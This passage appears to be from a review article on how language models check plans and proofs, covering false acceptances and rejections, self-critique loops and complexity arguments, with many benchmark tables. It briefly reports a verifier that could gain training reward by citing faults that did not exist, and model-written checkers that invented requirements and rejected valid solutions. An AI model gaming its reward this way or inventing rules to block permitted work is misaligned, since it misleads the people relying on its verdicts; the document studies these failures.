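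A verifier may even accept an answer that contains nothing to check. *Checking the Checkers* describes experiments in which the submitted answer was a single symbol or a generic opening phrase. On average, Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% of these answers and GPT-4o accepted 14.6%. These experiments did not test planning, and GPT-4 accepted none of the 100 random Blocksworld plans. Empty answers are therefore probably a greater danger when a verifier has no explicit list of conditions to check.

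**The model keeps a wrong record of the state.** A verifier can test every precondition and still accept a bad plan if that record is wrong. Step 6 of the twelve-step plan stacks b3 on b2. If the verifier adds "b3 is on b2" to its record but doesn't delete "b2 is clear", step 9 will pass all three tests.

Published traces contain several errors about where blocks are. In one from Stechly and colleagues, GPT-4 rejected a plan because it thought a blue block was on a yellow one, when it was on a red one. The plan was in fact invalid, but because it tried two steps later to pick up the red block from under the blue one. In the checks printed by Bohnet and colleagues, the model twice lost the fact that b2 was on the table after b3 went on top of it, which made the plan look worse than it was. Failing to add a fact can cause a false negative, whereas a false positive can occur when the model fails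 to delete a fact that is no longer true.

Newer models still have difficulty keeping track of changes. In *As Expected?* (2026), Qwen3.6-Flash predicted the effect of each action it took and then judged whether the result matched. It was right in 202 of 232 cases (87%) where the action had failed and the state was unchanged, but in only 44 of 68 (65%) where the action had succeeded and the model had to work out what was different. These accuracies do not distinguish false positives from other mistakes.

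**The model overlooks an unmet goal.** Suppose the six-step solution to the blocks problem ended after step 4. Every action would be possible. Block b2 would be on b5 and b1 would be on b4, but b3 would still be on the table. A verifier that checked only the actions' preconditions would accept this plan.

GPT-4 made a clearer mistake in a trace from Stechly and colleagues. The goal was to have red on orange, blue on red and yellow on blue. After two rejections, the generator wrote a plan whose actions were all possible, but the plan built a tower of red, blue, orange and yellow, from bottom to top. GPT-4 accepted it even though only blue was in the right place, with red on the table and yellow on orange. The generator had changed its plan to avoid the impossible actions described in the feedback, and in doing so had given up most of the goal.

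**The verdict contradicts the model's own working.** In the last check in the trace from Bohnet and colleagues, the model assesses the eight-step blocks plan, which is valid. After step 6, its record lists b3 as both clear and not clear, which could support either verdict if a later step depended on b3. The record also no longer includes "b2 is on b5", one of the three goals, although nothing had moved b2. That fact is still missing after step 8, so the goal is unmet according to the record. Yet the model's conclusion lists "b2 is on b5" as part of the final state and accepts the plan.

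The verdict was right, because b2 was on b5, but the model did not get that fact from its last recorded state. It may have carried the fact over from an earlier step or copied it from the goal. If it copied the goal, doing the same thing on a plan that had moved b2 away would produce a false positive. A reader who saw only the verdict or the conclusion would have no reason to suspect a problem.

**The model checks a different plan.** A verifier that copies out each action before testing it can copy the wrong action, or correct a faulty one without saying so. Its check may then be correct for the copied plan but not apply to the original. In the appendix from Bohnet and colleagues, the twelve-step plan appears above the check that accepts the eight-step one. This mismatch would be a false positive of this kind if the model had received the twelve-step plan.

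A printing error is more likely, because the model had already rejected the twelve-step plan at the start of the trace. In the Mystery Blocksworld example, too, the second check begins with a different action from the plan printed above it, and that plan repeats the first, rejected candidate. Whoever assembled the appendix probably pasted in the wrong plan both times. A program could easily detect real mismatches by comparing the actions in the check with those in the submitted plan.

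### How often each cause occurs

Nobody seems to have counted these causes for formal plans. The largest comparable count is for computer programs. In *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces*, Bayer, Zetzsche and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models whether C programs had a particular property, such as always terminating. In half of the 500 tasks, the program lacked the property. The models had not written the programs, and formal verification tools had established the right answers.

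The models showed the familiar pattern of high recall and many false positives. Claude Opus 4.7 confirmed 98.3% of the correct cases and missed 8.0% of the violations, while Mistral Large 3 confirmed 97.8% and missed 49.8%. In one run of all 14 models, there were 1,069 false positives and only 148 false negatives. (The paper uses the opposite terms, because it counts a detected violation as the positive.) Claude Opus 4.7 then sorted the false positives by cause:

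| Cause | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Missed the input or path that triggers the fault | 474 | 44% |
| Found the fault but dismissed it | 292 | 27% |
| Reasoned incorrectly about logic, arithmetic or control flow | 207 | 19% |
| Confused "can happen" with "must happen" | 84 | 8% |
| Analysed the program superficially | 12 | 1% |

The second row most closely matches a verdict that contradicts its own working, and it covers more than a quarter of the false positives. In these cases, the model had the evidence for a rejection but dismissed it, often by appealing to how programs behave in practice instead of applying the formal definition. Asking for a more thorough search would not prevent these errors.

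In one published case, a program subtracts 2 from a whole number until it reaches zero. This type of number cannot be negative, so an odd number wraps around from 1 to a huge odd number and the program never ends. Mistral Large 3 detected the wrapping but accepted the program on the grounds that repeatedly subtracting 2 from an odd number would eventually give zero. This error could count as either a dismissed fault or faulty arithmetic, so the boundaries between the categories are not sharp. A language model sorted the cases into these categories, and people reviewed only some of them.

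Missed cases, the largest category, may matter less for plans. A C program can run in many ways, and a model may overlook the one that fails. A classical plan produces only one sequence of states, so a verifier that follows it carefully has no other paths to miss. The nearest equivalent is a precondition that the verifier never tests. Even among C programs, missed cases made up 68% of the false positives for memory safety but only 7% for termination, where the most common error was mistaking a program that can terminate for one that must.

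*Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) compared GPT-OSS-120B's verdicts on written mathematics solutions with those of a stronger model, GPT-5.4, and inspected the 17 cases in which they disagreed. In these cases, GPT-OSS-120B made ten false positives and three false negatives. All ten false positives were solutions that left out an important step, though many were on the right track. Such an omission leaves no false statement for a verifier to detect. The comparison could not detect errors that both models made, so there may have been other false positives, perhaps with different causes.

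## False negatives: rejecting a plan that works

How often GPT-4 rejected correct answers varied widely between tests. In the 2023 experiment, it rejected only one of 55 correct final plans. Stechly and colleagues later tested it in four domains. It accepted most valid answers in two of them and rejected more than 95% of valid answers in the other two.

### Four domains and their test answers

Two of the domains were puzzles. In Game of 24, the player combines four given numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. In graph colouring, the player gives each point (vertex) in a graph one of a limited number of colours so that no line (edge) joins two vertices of the same colour.

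The other two domains were Blocksworld and Mystery Blocksworld, which replaces the usual words with unrelated ones:

| Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|
| pick up x | attack x |
| put down x | succumb x |
| stack x on y | overcome x from y |
| unstack x from y | feast x from y |
| x is clear | province x |
| x is on the table | planet x |
| the hand is empty | harmony |
| the hand holds x | pain x |
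| x is on y | x craves y |

The rules are otherwise the same, and the prompt includes them all. For example, "attack x" requires province x, planet x and harmony. A validator such as VAL would return the same result for a plan and its translation.

The researchers tested the verdicts outside the loop, on five sets of answers per domain. One set was correct, one was random and one came from GPT-4. The other two contained deliberate faults:

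- In Game of 24, one set had a wrong operation and the other a wrong number.
- In graph colouring, one set had a single edge with matching colours at both ends, and the other used too many colours.
- In the planning domains, one set had an impossible action and the other missed the goal.

Each set had 100 answers, except that the four sets of Game of 24 expressions not written by GPT-4 had 1,000 each.

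| Domain | Valid answers | False-negative rate | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 1,029 of 4,100 | 20.7% | 79.3% | 10.4% | 71.8% | 69 points |
| Graph colouring | 118 of 500 | 95.8% | 4.2% | 6.5% | 16.7% | −2 points |
| Blocksworld | 155 of 500 | 15.5% | 84.5% | 18.6% | 67.2% | 66 points |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 103 of 500 | 97.1% | 2.9% | 0.5% | 60.0% | 2 points |

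The graph-colouring verdicts were slightly worse than chance. GPT-4 accepted 25 of the 382 invalid colourings but only 5 of the 118 valid ones. With so few acceptances, the worse-than-chance result could be bad luck, but there is no sign that the verdicts carried any information. Their accuracy was 72.4%, lower than the 76.4% that a program that rejected everything would have scored. In Mystery Blocksworld, GPT-4 got only one more verdict right out of 500 than such a program would have. Its 60% precision there is based on five acceptances, three of which were right.

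The Blocksworld row uses the 64 false positives from the summary table, not the 49 from the detailed breakdown. A copying error may explain the gap. The breakdown gives identical results in Blocksworld and Mystery Blocksworld for constructed plans that miss the goal, with 98 of 100 rejected and the right fault named in 12. Those figures fit the Mystery total. The Blocksworld total would be exactly 64 if GPT-4 had accepted 17 of the Blocksworld plans that missed the goal, instead of 2, and GPT-4 would then be worse at noticing missed goals than the breakdown suggests. The paper's accuracy figure for Blocksworld, 71.8%, matches neither count, since 64 false positives and 24 false negatives would make it 82.4%. Discrimination is 66 points with 64 false positives and 70 with 49, so the comparison between domains holds either way.

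GPT-4 therefore did not have high recall in every domain. In Blocksworld its false positive and false negative rates were close, and in Game of 24 it wrongly rejected a larger share of answers than it wrongly accepted. In the other two domains it rejected almost everything, valid or not.

### The same planning problem in unfamiliar words

The two planning domains differ only in vocabulary, which makes the contrast between them the most informative. GPT-4 accepted 78 of the 100 valid plans constructed for Blocksworld, but only 3 of the 100 for Mystery Blocksworld. A verifier that applied the stated rules would have done equally well on both. Stechly and colleagues suspect that language models do something closer to approximate retrieval from their training data than to reasoning, in which case familiar wording would matter.

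However, small mistakes could explain the drop without a total breakdown in reasoning, because a valid plan has to pass every test. The six-step blocks plan from earlier has 14 preconditions and three goals, or 17 tests. If a verifier wrongly marks each test as failed with probability e, independently, it accepts the plan with probability (1 − e)¹⁷. This is 84% when e is 1%, but only 3% when e is 19%. A model that judged four-fifths of the individual tests correctly could still reject nearly every valid plan. It would also reject nearly every invalid one, as GPT-4 did in Mystery Blocksworld.

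Later results show that self-checking can still work when problems use unfamiliar words. Bohnet and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro a similar set of disguised problems. Its first plan was valid for 22.3% of them. The loop solved 35.2% when the model checked its own plans and 37.3% when VAL checked them. Bohnet and colleagues did not publish the false-negative rate for these problems, but a verifier that rejected 97% of valid plans could hardly have come so close to VAL. Unlike the GPT-4 experiment, this one used a newer model, problems written in PDDL, worked examples, and instructions to check every action, any of which could have made the difference.

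### Four causes of false negatives

The published critiques and results point to four ways in which a verifier can come to reject a correct answer.

In graph colouring, GPT-4 mostly invented constraints. When it checked the 100 constructed correct colourings, it described nonexistent edges in 72 cases and misstated a vertex's colour in 29. It typically picked two vertices of the same colour and claimed that an edge joined them. Any correct colouring has many same-coloured pairs. One published example has 14 vertices and three colours, so at least 26 pairs of vertices must share a colour, and one false edge between any of these pairs is enough for a rejection.

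In the trace for that graph, GPT-4 flagged an edge between vertices 0 and 3, which had the same colour. The graph had no such edge, although the colouring did break the rule elsewhere. The generator's next answer changed vertex 3 to the same colour as vertex 11, which is a real neighbour.

In Mystery Blocksworld, GPT-4 claimed that preconditions were unmet when they were met. In one trace, the blocks start in a single tower, with b on c, c on d, and d on a. The only possible first action is to unstack b from c, which the disguised wording calls "feast b from c". GPT-4 wrote a plan that began with this action, then rejected the plan, claiming that the initial state lacked "province b", which the prompt lists. The plan did fail at its third step, so the verdict was right, but the same objection would rule out every valid plan for this problem.

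The generator proposed the correct first action again in round four. GPT-4 listed the action's three preconditions as true but rejected it on the grounds that b was not "the Province object". None of the remaining 11 plans began with that action, so none could have worked.

In Game of 24, GPT-4 sometimes calculated an expression correctly and then gave the wrong verdict. It had to calculate each expression's value and then judge the expression. Of the 1,000 constructed correct expressions, GPT-4 evaluated 816 to 24 but accepted only 791, so at least 25 of its 209 rejections followed a correct calculation. Some of these rejections may not contradict the calculation. GPT-4 also had to judge whether the expression used only the given numbers, but the version of the prompt printed in the appendix does not list those numbers, so GPT-4 may have rejected some expressions on that ground.

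Most of the other rejections in this set probably came from bad arithmetic. Arithmetic errors change the verdict much less often when an expression is wrong, because a miscalculated value is still unlikely to be 24. GPT-4 correctly evaluated only 48.8% of the random expressions, yet 95.5% of its verdicts on them were right.

A verifier may also **mistake an unusual answer for a wrong one**, though the evidence from planning is weak. GPT-4 accepted 53 of its own 55 valid Blocksworld plans and 78 of the 100 constructed ones, perhaps because the constructed plans looked less familiar. But the possible reuse of plans from the 2023 loop could also explain the difference.

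The evidence from mathematics is clearer, and even ordinary programs make this mistake there. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested rule-based checkers on rewritten answers certified as equivalent to the originals. On 15,704 rewrites in the white-space category, three checkers rejected 50.0%, 37.2% and 4.4%. Language models can be similarly rigid about how an argument is written. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* attributes two of GPT-OSS-120B's three false negatives to the model being too strict about arguments that used a similar pattern of reasoning several times.

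### What the rejections did to the loop

Stechly and colleagues also ran repair loops of up to 15 rounds on 100 problems per domain. In one version, GPT-4 gave its verdict straight away. In another, the prompt asked it to reason step by step first (chain of thought). In a third, a correct program checked each answer and reported the first error.

| Domain | One answer, no check | GPT-4 checks | GPT-4 checks step by step | Program checks |
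|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 32% | 38% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 0% | 37% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 53% | 87% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 5% | 8% |

The damage is clearest in graph colouring, where GPT-4 solved 16% of the problems when it answered once but only 2% when it checked its own work. With a recall of 4%, the verifier would have accepted about one of 16 correct first answers. It sent the others back to the generator, citing errors they did not contain, and the later answers were usually worse. Self-checking helped in Blocksworld, where GPT-4 recognised most valid plans.

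Stechly and colleagues attribute the poor results mostly to false negatives, but this explanation fits Game of 24 less well. GPT-4 accepted 79% of correct expressions there and 10.4% of incorrect ones, but only about 5% of its first answers were correct. At that base rate, its recall and false-positive rate give a precision of 29%, so most accepted answers would be wrong. The real precision was probably lower, because GPT-4's verdicts on its own expressions were right only 71% of the time. Step-by-step checking cut the false-positive rate to 0.2% and raised recall to 95.7%, and the loop then solved 32% of the problems.

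Step-by-step checking also reduced the false negative rate in the two worst domains, but only to 60.2% in graph colouring and 72.8% in Mystery Blocksworld. In Blocksworld the rate rose from 15.5% to 23.9%. The graph-colouring loop still solved no problems. If 16 first answers were correct and the verifier accepted 40% of them, the loop should have kept about six. Recall on the test set evidently did not predict recall inside the loop well.

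### Over-strict checking in newer models

The GPT-4 results are old, but newer models also reject correct work. The best recent evidence comes from mathematics and software, where it can be harder to determine whether work is correct than in classical planning.

Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, asked 11 models to judge 888 model-written proofs at university level. Mathematicians with PhD-level training had decided which were valid. Five of the models show the range:

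| Model | Recall | False-positive rate | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest reasoning setting | 78.9% | 26.7% | 52 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 29.4% | 49 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 62.1% | 34 points |
| Intern-S2-Preview-35B | 95.2% | 61.3% | 34 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.9% | 35.0% | 32 points |

Claude and Intern-S2 showed the common pattern of high recall and many false positives. GPT-5.5 was stricter. It rejected 95 valid proofs and accepted 112 invalid ones, while Intern-S2 rejected only 17 valid proofs but accepted 251 invalid ones. Kong and colleagues attribute 94 of GPT-5.5's 95 false negatives to excessive strictness. The model often treated conventional omissions, equivalent formulations or harmless choices of notation as serious errors.

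Some of GPT-5.5's false negatives may reflect a different standard more than a false belief. The experts distinguished fatal errors from slips that a minor correction could fix, and a stricter examiner might count some of those slips as fatal. In classical planning, whether a plan works is not a matter of judgement, so these rates may not carry over to plans.

Training can make a verifier too strict. When Kong and colleagues added difficult proofs, most of them flawed, to their verifier's training data, recall fell from 66.1% to 56.8%, while the share of invalid proofs rejected rose from 72.1% to 79.8%. Adding about 1,200 repaired, valid proofs raised recall to 81.4%. The test set had only 94 proofs, but the effect was large.

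Training can also reward a verifier for inventing faults. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a verifier trained to match experts' scores for proofs. When a proof was flawed, the verifier could earn full reward by giving the right score while citing faults that didn't exist. Training does discourage false negatives directly, because inventing a fault in a sound proof would lower the score the verifier gave and reduce its reward. But it doesn't discourage inventing faults in flawed proofs, so the developers trained a second model to check whether the reported faults were real.

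A verifier can report many faults that don't exist even when most of its rejections are correct. *When Verification Fails* (2026) reports a self-verification test on 198 problems from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Its counts imply that the verifier rejected 26 of 69 correct solutions, or 38%. It also rejected 75 of 129 incorrect solutions, but identified the actual error in only 19 of those 75. In the other 56, the model reached the right verdict for a wrong or unrelated reason.

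Language models can also write checking programs that reject valid solutions. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked 19 models to write a checking program for each of 222 tasks, such as repairing software or handling a customer's bank request. The programs then judged thousands of hidden solutions, including several valid ones per task. Every model's programs were better at rejecting invalid solutions than at accepting valid ones. Recall, the share of valid solutions accepted, ranged from 21% to 70%, while the share of invalid solutions rejected ranged from 79% to 96%. These verdicts came from programs, and a model that writes a strict program may be lenient when asked to judge a solution itself.

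Among the nine models with detailed records, 88% to 96% of false negatives came from programs that rejected everything. For some tasks, then, no solution can pass, however many the generator tries, so a recall of 70% does not mean that each valid solution has a 70% chance of acceptance.

Yin and colleagues traced some of these failures to requirements the models had made up. For a banking task, GPT-6 Astra wrote a list of permitted operations but left out a harmless query that the instructions allowed. The program rejected all nine valid solutions because they included that query. For a repair to the plotting library Matplotlib, programs forbade changes to a folder even though the task allowed them, and rejected all four valid repairs.

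The models had tested their programs, but the tests could not expose the mistakes. Yin and colleagues examined 16 faulty programs, chosen to explain failures and not to estimate how common each type was. For eight of them, the model had tested only solutions that satisfied the made-up requirement. For the other eight, no test had shown the program accepting a complete solution.

Zhou and colleagues found that verifiers tend to reject more correct answers on harder problems. *Checking the Checkers* cites one of their verifiers, which rejected 49.0% of correct answers in the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% in the easiest. If the same holds for planning, a verifier will reject the largest share of valid plans on the problems where the generator finds the fewest.

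## Is checking a plan easier than making one?

Researchers who let a model check its own plans usually expect it to be better at checking than at planning. Kambhampati and colleagues trace this expectation to a classical argument from computational complexity, the study of how much time and memory a problem requires. Spelled out, the argument has three premises:

1. Checking a plan takes work proportional to its length, while finding one can require a search that grows exponentially.
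2. Whatever is easier for an algorithm is also easier for a language model.
3. A model that checks plans better than it writes them can use its own verdicts to improve.

### Checking is easier for an algorithm

A validator such as VAL goes through a plan once. No Blocksworld action has more than three preconditions, so a 20-step plan needs at most 60 tests, plus one for each goal. A planner has to choose the steps, and if four actions were possible at every point, there would be about a trillion sequences of 20 actions. Good planning programs avoid looking at most of them, but no known method manages this on every problem. Classical planning is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable (polynomial) amount of memory.

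This describes the worst case, and Blocksworld is much easier. Putting every block on the table and then building the goal towers from the bottom up always works. This method never takes more than four actions per block, and it would solve the blocks problem from earlier in 12 steps. Finding the shortest plan is hard, but a valid plan doesn't have to be the shortest. If models turn out to check Blocksworld plans better than they write them, exponential search is unlikely to be the reason.

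### Why a language model might be different

Kambhampati and colleagues object to extending the argument from algorithms to language models. Like Stechly and colleagues, they suspect that models retrieve approximate answers from their training data instead of reasoning. If so, the complexity of a task should not affect how well models do it. A model would criticise plans well only if its training data had included corrections as well as correct answers.

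Kambhampati and colleagues also point out that a model takes a constant time to produce each word, however hard the question. A model that answers "valid" straight away therefore cannot have spent longer on a difficult plan than on an easy one. A model prompted to reason step by step can use more words, and so more time, on harder problems, but they say in a footnote that such prompts essentially change the question.

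In *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans*, Sarrof, Du and colleagues (2026) asked whether a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, can judge longer plans after learning to judge short ones. They studied the case where the transformer judges each plan in a single pass, without step-by-step reasoning.

Whether checking a plan is easier than making one depends on how the domain is written. In a well-formed domain, such as Blocksworld, every effect of an action changes something, so no action makes a fact true when it is already true. Transformers can then learn to work out whether a fact holds by counting the steps that make it true and the steps that make it false. In the twelve-step blocks plan, "b2 is clear" is false at the start. Steps 1 and 4 make it true, and steps 3 and 6 make it false. That gives 0 + 2 − 2 = 0, so b2 is not clear at step 9 and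 the plan fails.

Counting fails if an action can leave things as they were. Suppose a plan adds red to a bag of coloured balls twice, then removes all the red balls. The count is 2 − 1 = 1, but the bag contains no red balls. The network instead has to find the last action that affected the fact, and the theory predicts that it will not learn to do this reliably on plans longer than those in its training.

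Sarrof and colleagues trained networks on plans of 11 to 100 actions and tested them on plans of up to 200, and the results fit the theory. The sharpest contrast came from Lights Out, a puzzle in which pressing a light switches it and its neighbours. When the effect of a press depended on which lights were on, the networks did no better than chance. When the researchers rewrote the puzzle with a separate action for each combination of lights, the networks judged even the longer plans perfectly. An ordinary program could check either version in one pass, so a check that is easy for an algorithm can still be too hard for a transformer that answers immediately.

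### Making the model carry out the check

A model that writes out its reasoning can instead record the state after each action, so that it only has to compare the next action with the latest record. Bohnet and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, built their self-critique method on this idea. They used models from October 2024, mainly Gemini 1.5 Pro, in a repair loop. The critique prompt, described earlier, has the model copy out each action's preconditions, check them and write down the resulting state. In most experiments, the planning prompt contained 16 solved examples.

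Longer plans get longer critiques, just as they take VAL more work to check. The next table compares the self-critique loop with a single unchecked plan and with a loop that used VAL. The last column gives self-critique's improvement as a share of VAL's.

| Problems | One plan, no check | Self-critique | Perfect checker (VAL) | Share of VAL's improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3 to 5 blocks | 49.8% | 85.5% | 91.5% | 86% |
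| Blocksworld, 3 to 7 blocks | 57.2% | 79.5% | 92.7% | 63% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 22.3% | 35.2% | 37.3% | 86% |
| Logistics | 60.7% | 93.2% | 95.0% | 95% |
| Logistics, harder set | 18.9% | 32.8% | 38.8% | 70% |
| Mini-Grid | 57.7% | 75.2% | 79.8% | 79% |
| Mini-Grid, harder set | 39.7% | 43.5% | 52.3% | 30% |

Logistics problems involve delivering packages by truck and plane, and in Mini-Grid a robot uses keys to move through rooms. With a majority vote over five critiques, the loop solved 89.3% of the problems with 3 to 5 blocks, close to the 91.5% with VAL. In GPT-4's loop from 2023, self-checking produced only 31% of the improvement that VAL did.

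The Mystery Blocksworld result is the hardest to reconcile with the retrieval explanation. Disguising the words cut the share of valid first plans by more than half, yet self-critique still achieved the same share of VAL's improvement as it did with ordinary words. If the model had judged plans by their resemblance to familiar ones, the disguise should have ruined its checks too. However, the disguised vocabulary had been public since 2023 and could have been in the training data.

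Self-critique did less well on the harder sets. Longer plans give the model more chances to record a state wrongly, which could explain the drop. On the harder Mini-Grid set, the 3.8-point gain is small enough to be due to chance. Some Mini-Grid runs also ended early because the prompt grew too long.

### What happens without the instructions

The loop solved far fewer problems when the critique prompt was less detailed. The full results, on 1,000 problems with 3 to 7 blocks, also include a version of the prompt with only the domain definition removed. In each version, between 55% and 56% of first plans were valid.

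| Critique prompt | Problems solved | Rounds per problem | Invalid plans accepted (rough upper estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain definition and three numbered instructions | 79.5% | 3.1 | 9% |
| Numbered instructions only | 74.4% | 2.9 | 12% |
| Neither, but "verify each action" | 64.0% | 2.1 | 26% |
| Neither, only "verify the plan as chain-of-thought" | 57.5% | 1.7 | 38% |

The last column is an estimate like the one for GPT-4's loop. With the full prompt, the model gave about 3,050 verdicts, of which at most 1,000 were acceptances and at least 2,050 were rejections. Since 795 problems were solved, at most 205 runs ended with the model accepting an invalid plan. If nearly all the rejections were correct, the model accepted at most 205 of 2,255 invalid plans, or 9%. As with GPT-4, a few hopeless runs could make the true rate higher. Still, the same calculation gives about four times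 as many false positives for the weakest prompt.

Removing the domain definition lowered the score by only five points. The model was still instructed to take preconditions "from the domain definition", and it presumably recalled the rules of Blocksworld from memory, which may have been enough. The instructions mattered most for applying the rules to a particular plan, since the score fell by another 17 points when the model was no longer told how to go through the actions.

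The remaining errors were mostly false positives, so recall was high and precision was lower. As in the GPT-4 experiment, the loop inflates recall but not precision. With the full prompt, at least about four in five of the plans the model accepted were valid.

The method needs no outside checker while it runs, though the researchers made minor use of one, VAL, in preparing one version of it. In some experiments, including the one with 3 to 5 blocks, the critique prompt contained eight worked critiques, and the researchers made sure that the verdicts in them agreed with VAL's. The worked critiques probably made little difference, since the loop solved 79.7% of the problems with 3 to 7 blocks when the prompt included them and 79.5% when it didn't.

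The comparison between planning and checking was also uneven, which is a more serious problem. The planning prompt told the model to provide only the plan, while the critique prompt had it write out every state. Some of the advantage of checking may therefore come from writing out the states, rather than from checking being an easier task. A model that wrote out every state while planning might have made fewer mistakes.

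### Model, prompt or notation?

The model, the prompts and the notation all differed from those in the early GPT-4 studies. Bohnet and colleagues separated some of these factors by giving Gemini 1.5 Pro one solved example and the critique templates from Stechly and colleagues, in English and in PDDL:

| Notation and critique | No check | Self-critique | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, fixed format | 18.5% | 19.2% | +0.7 points |
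| English, step-by-step reasoning | 20.3% | 29.7% | +9.4 points |
| PDDL, fixed format | 40.3% | 47.3% | +7.0 points |
| PDDL, step-by-step reasoning | 39.2% | 65.0% | +25.8 points |

Even with a newer model, self-critique achieved almost nothing when the problems were in English and the model did not reason step by step. Step-by-step reasoning helped in both English and PDDL, but much more in PDDL, where each precondition appears as a separate item that the model can copy and compare. PDDL also doubled the share of valid first plans, so it may have made plans easier to revise as well as to judge. These two effects are hard to separate without a run that used VAL under the same conditions.

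The results also depend on the model. Step-by-step reasoning had not helped GPT-4's loop in Blocksworld. With the full critique prompt, self-critique raised GPT-4o's score from 42.8% to 64.2% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 68.0% to 89.5%. Gemma 2 27B, a smaller open model, did not improve in Blocksworld.

Checking a plan is easier than making one for a capable language model, as it is for algorithms, when the model carries out the checking procedure. Most of this advantage disappears when the model judges the plan as a whole. Kambhampati and colleagues were right that low complexity alone would not make a model's verdicts good. But their broader claim that language models cannot verify plans no longer fits the evidence, at least for short plans with explicit rules.

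### Plan validation in reasoning models

Reasoning models, which produce a long chain of reasoning before they answer, may carry out the procedure without detailed instructions. *ACPBench* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2024) tested two early ones, OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, on seven planning tasks in 13 domains. In one task, plan validation, the models answered yes-or-no questions about a sequence of actions, such as whether it was a plan for the goal. They also chose which of four descriptions fit a sequence: badly formed, impossible to carry out, possible to carry out but failing to reach the goal, or a valid plan.

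| Model | Yes or no | Choice of four |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61.5% | 53.9% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 77.2% | 62.9% |
| o1-mini | 81.5% | 56.2% |
| o1-preview | 90.0% | 63.1% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 25% |

The reasoning models did best on the yes-or-no questions, but had little or no advantage in identifying what kind of sequence they were given. The comparison also favours them, because Kokel and colleagues limited the ordinary models to 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) per answer, while o1-preview used an average of 5,705 on the multiple-choice questions across all tasks. A check that writes out every state of a long plan might not fit within 1,024 tokens.

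ACPBench also allows a more direct test of whether complexity predicts what models find difficult. Two of its tasks are much harder for an algorithm than plan validation in the worst case. One is deciding whether a fact can ever become true, and the other is recognising a landmark, which is a fact that must become true at some point in every valid plan. Both are PSPACE-hard, yet GPT-4o scored 79.2% and 95.4% on the yes-or-no versions and only 61.5% on validation, the opposite of what the argument predicts. However, Kokel and colleagues built many of the questions with fast methods that settle only the easier cases, so the questions were easier than the worst case suggests.

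The order was different in a later test. Kokel, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *ACPBench Hard*, replaced the fixed options with open-ended questions, which leave less room for guessing. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, gave these questions to 11 open models. Qwen3.5-27B, with its reasoning switched on, had the following scores:

| Task | Worst-case difficulty for an algorithm | Correct answers |
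|---|---|---|
| Find the first step of a plan that fails | Low | 93.1% |
| Say what an action changes | Low | 76.2% |
| List every action that is possible now | Low | 39.2% |
| Name a fact that can never become true | High | 56.9% |
| Name a landmark | High | 53.8% |
| Name an action that can never become possible | High | 6.9% |

The model now scored highest on validation and much lower on the tasks that can require a search of the whole state space. Still, a task's complexity only roughly predicts how well the model does. Listing the possible actions is trivial for a program, but the model often got it wrong, perhaps because a single omission makes the whole answer incorrect.

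Huang and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to the pattern of right and wrong answers across all the models, sizes and prompts. Two separate abilities explained the results better than one. The first, following actions and their effects, is the main one that validation requires. It improved strongly with model size and with step-by-step reasoning. The second, working out which states are reachable, hardly improved with either. If this pattern continues, larger reasoning models should improve faster at checking plans than at the parts of planning that depend on search.

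Qwen3.5-27B did better when it carried out the check itself than when it wrote a program to do it. When the model had to write Python code that encoded the problem and explored its states, its validation score fell from 93.1% to 55.4%. The code was reliable when it explored the states correctly, but the model often encoded the problem wrongly.

The answer to each question is the number of the failing step, so Qwen's 93.1% measures how well it locates a fault. The score does not show how Qwen would perform as a verifier in a loop, because the test does not measure whether a model would accept a bad plan or reject a good one. A model that finds the first fault in 93% of faulty plans might still report faults in valid ones.

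The strongest models are also missing from these tests. Huang and colleagues tested versions of Qwen, Gemma and Granite with up to 27 billion parameters, but not proprietary systems such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Corrêa and colleagues tested GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but only on writing plans, which they checked with VAL. A model that solves every problem in a domain must somehow keep its actions consistent, so it would probably also be good at checking plans in that domain. No separate false-positive and false-negative rates seem to be available for these models on classical plans.

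### From better checking to better plans

The last premise is that a model can improve its plans if it checks better than it plans. Comparing its accuracy at the two tasks is a poor way to test this. In graph colouring, GPT-4 judged 72% of answers correctly but solved only 16% of the problems. Yet self-checking made its results worse, because it rejected nearly every answer, including correct ones.

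The comparison can also understate how useful a model is as a checker. Suppose 90% of a model's plans are valid, and it accepts 80% of the valid plans and 20% of the invalid ones. Only 80% of its verdicts are right, so it checks less accurately than it plans. But 97% of the plans it accepts are valid. To be useful as a filter, the model needs to accept valid plans at a higher rate than invalid ones, as the formula for verifier gain shows.

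Filtering can only find valid plans that the generator produces. A repair loop can go further if the critique helps the generator write a better plan. In Bohnet and colleagues' experiment, only 4.7% of the first plans for scheduling satellite observations were valid, but the loop solved 91.4% of the problems. With eleven independent attempts at 4.7% each, even a perfect checker would have found a valid plan for at most 41% of the problems. The critiques or the failed plans in the prompt must therefore have helped the model write better plans. This domain had only 21 problems, but the difference is too large to be chance.

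Finding a fault does not always help a model fix it. In *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection*, Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2024) trained Qwen2, a 7-billion-parameter model, on plans with deliberate mistakes, each followed by a special marker and the right step. The best version of the model flagged wrong steps with 99.2% recall and 90.5% precision, where "positive" means a flagged error. But the training did not improve the model's plans. On problems that needed 17 to 32 actions, 32.6% of plans were valid with this training and 35.0% without it, in otherwise identical models.

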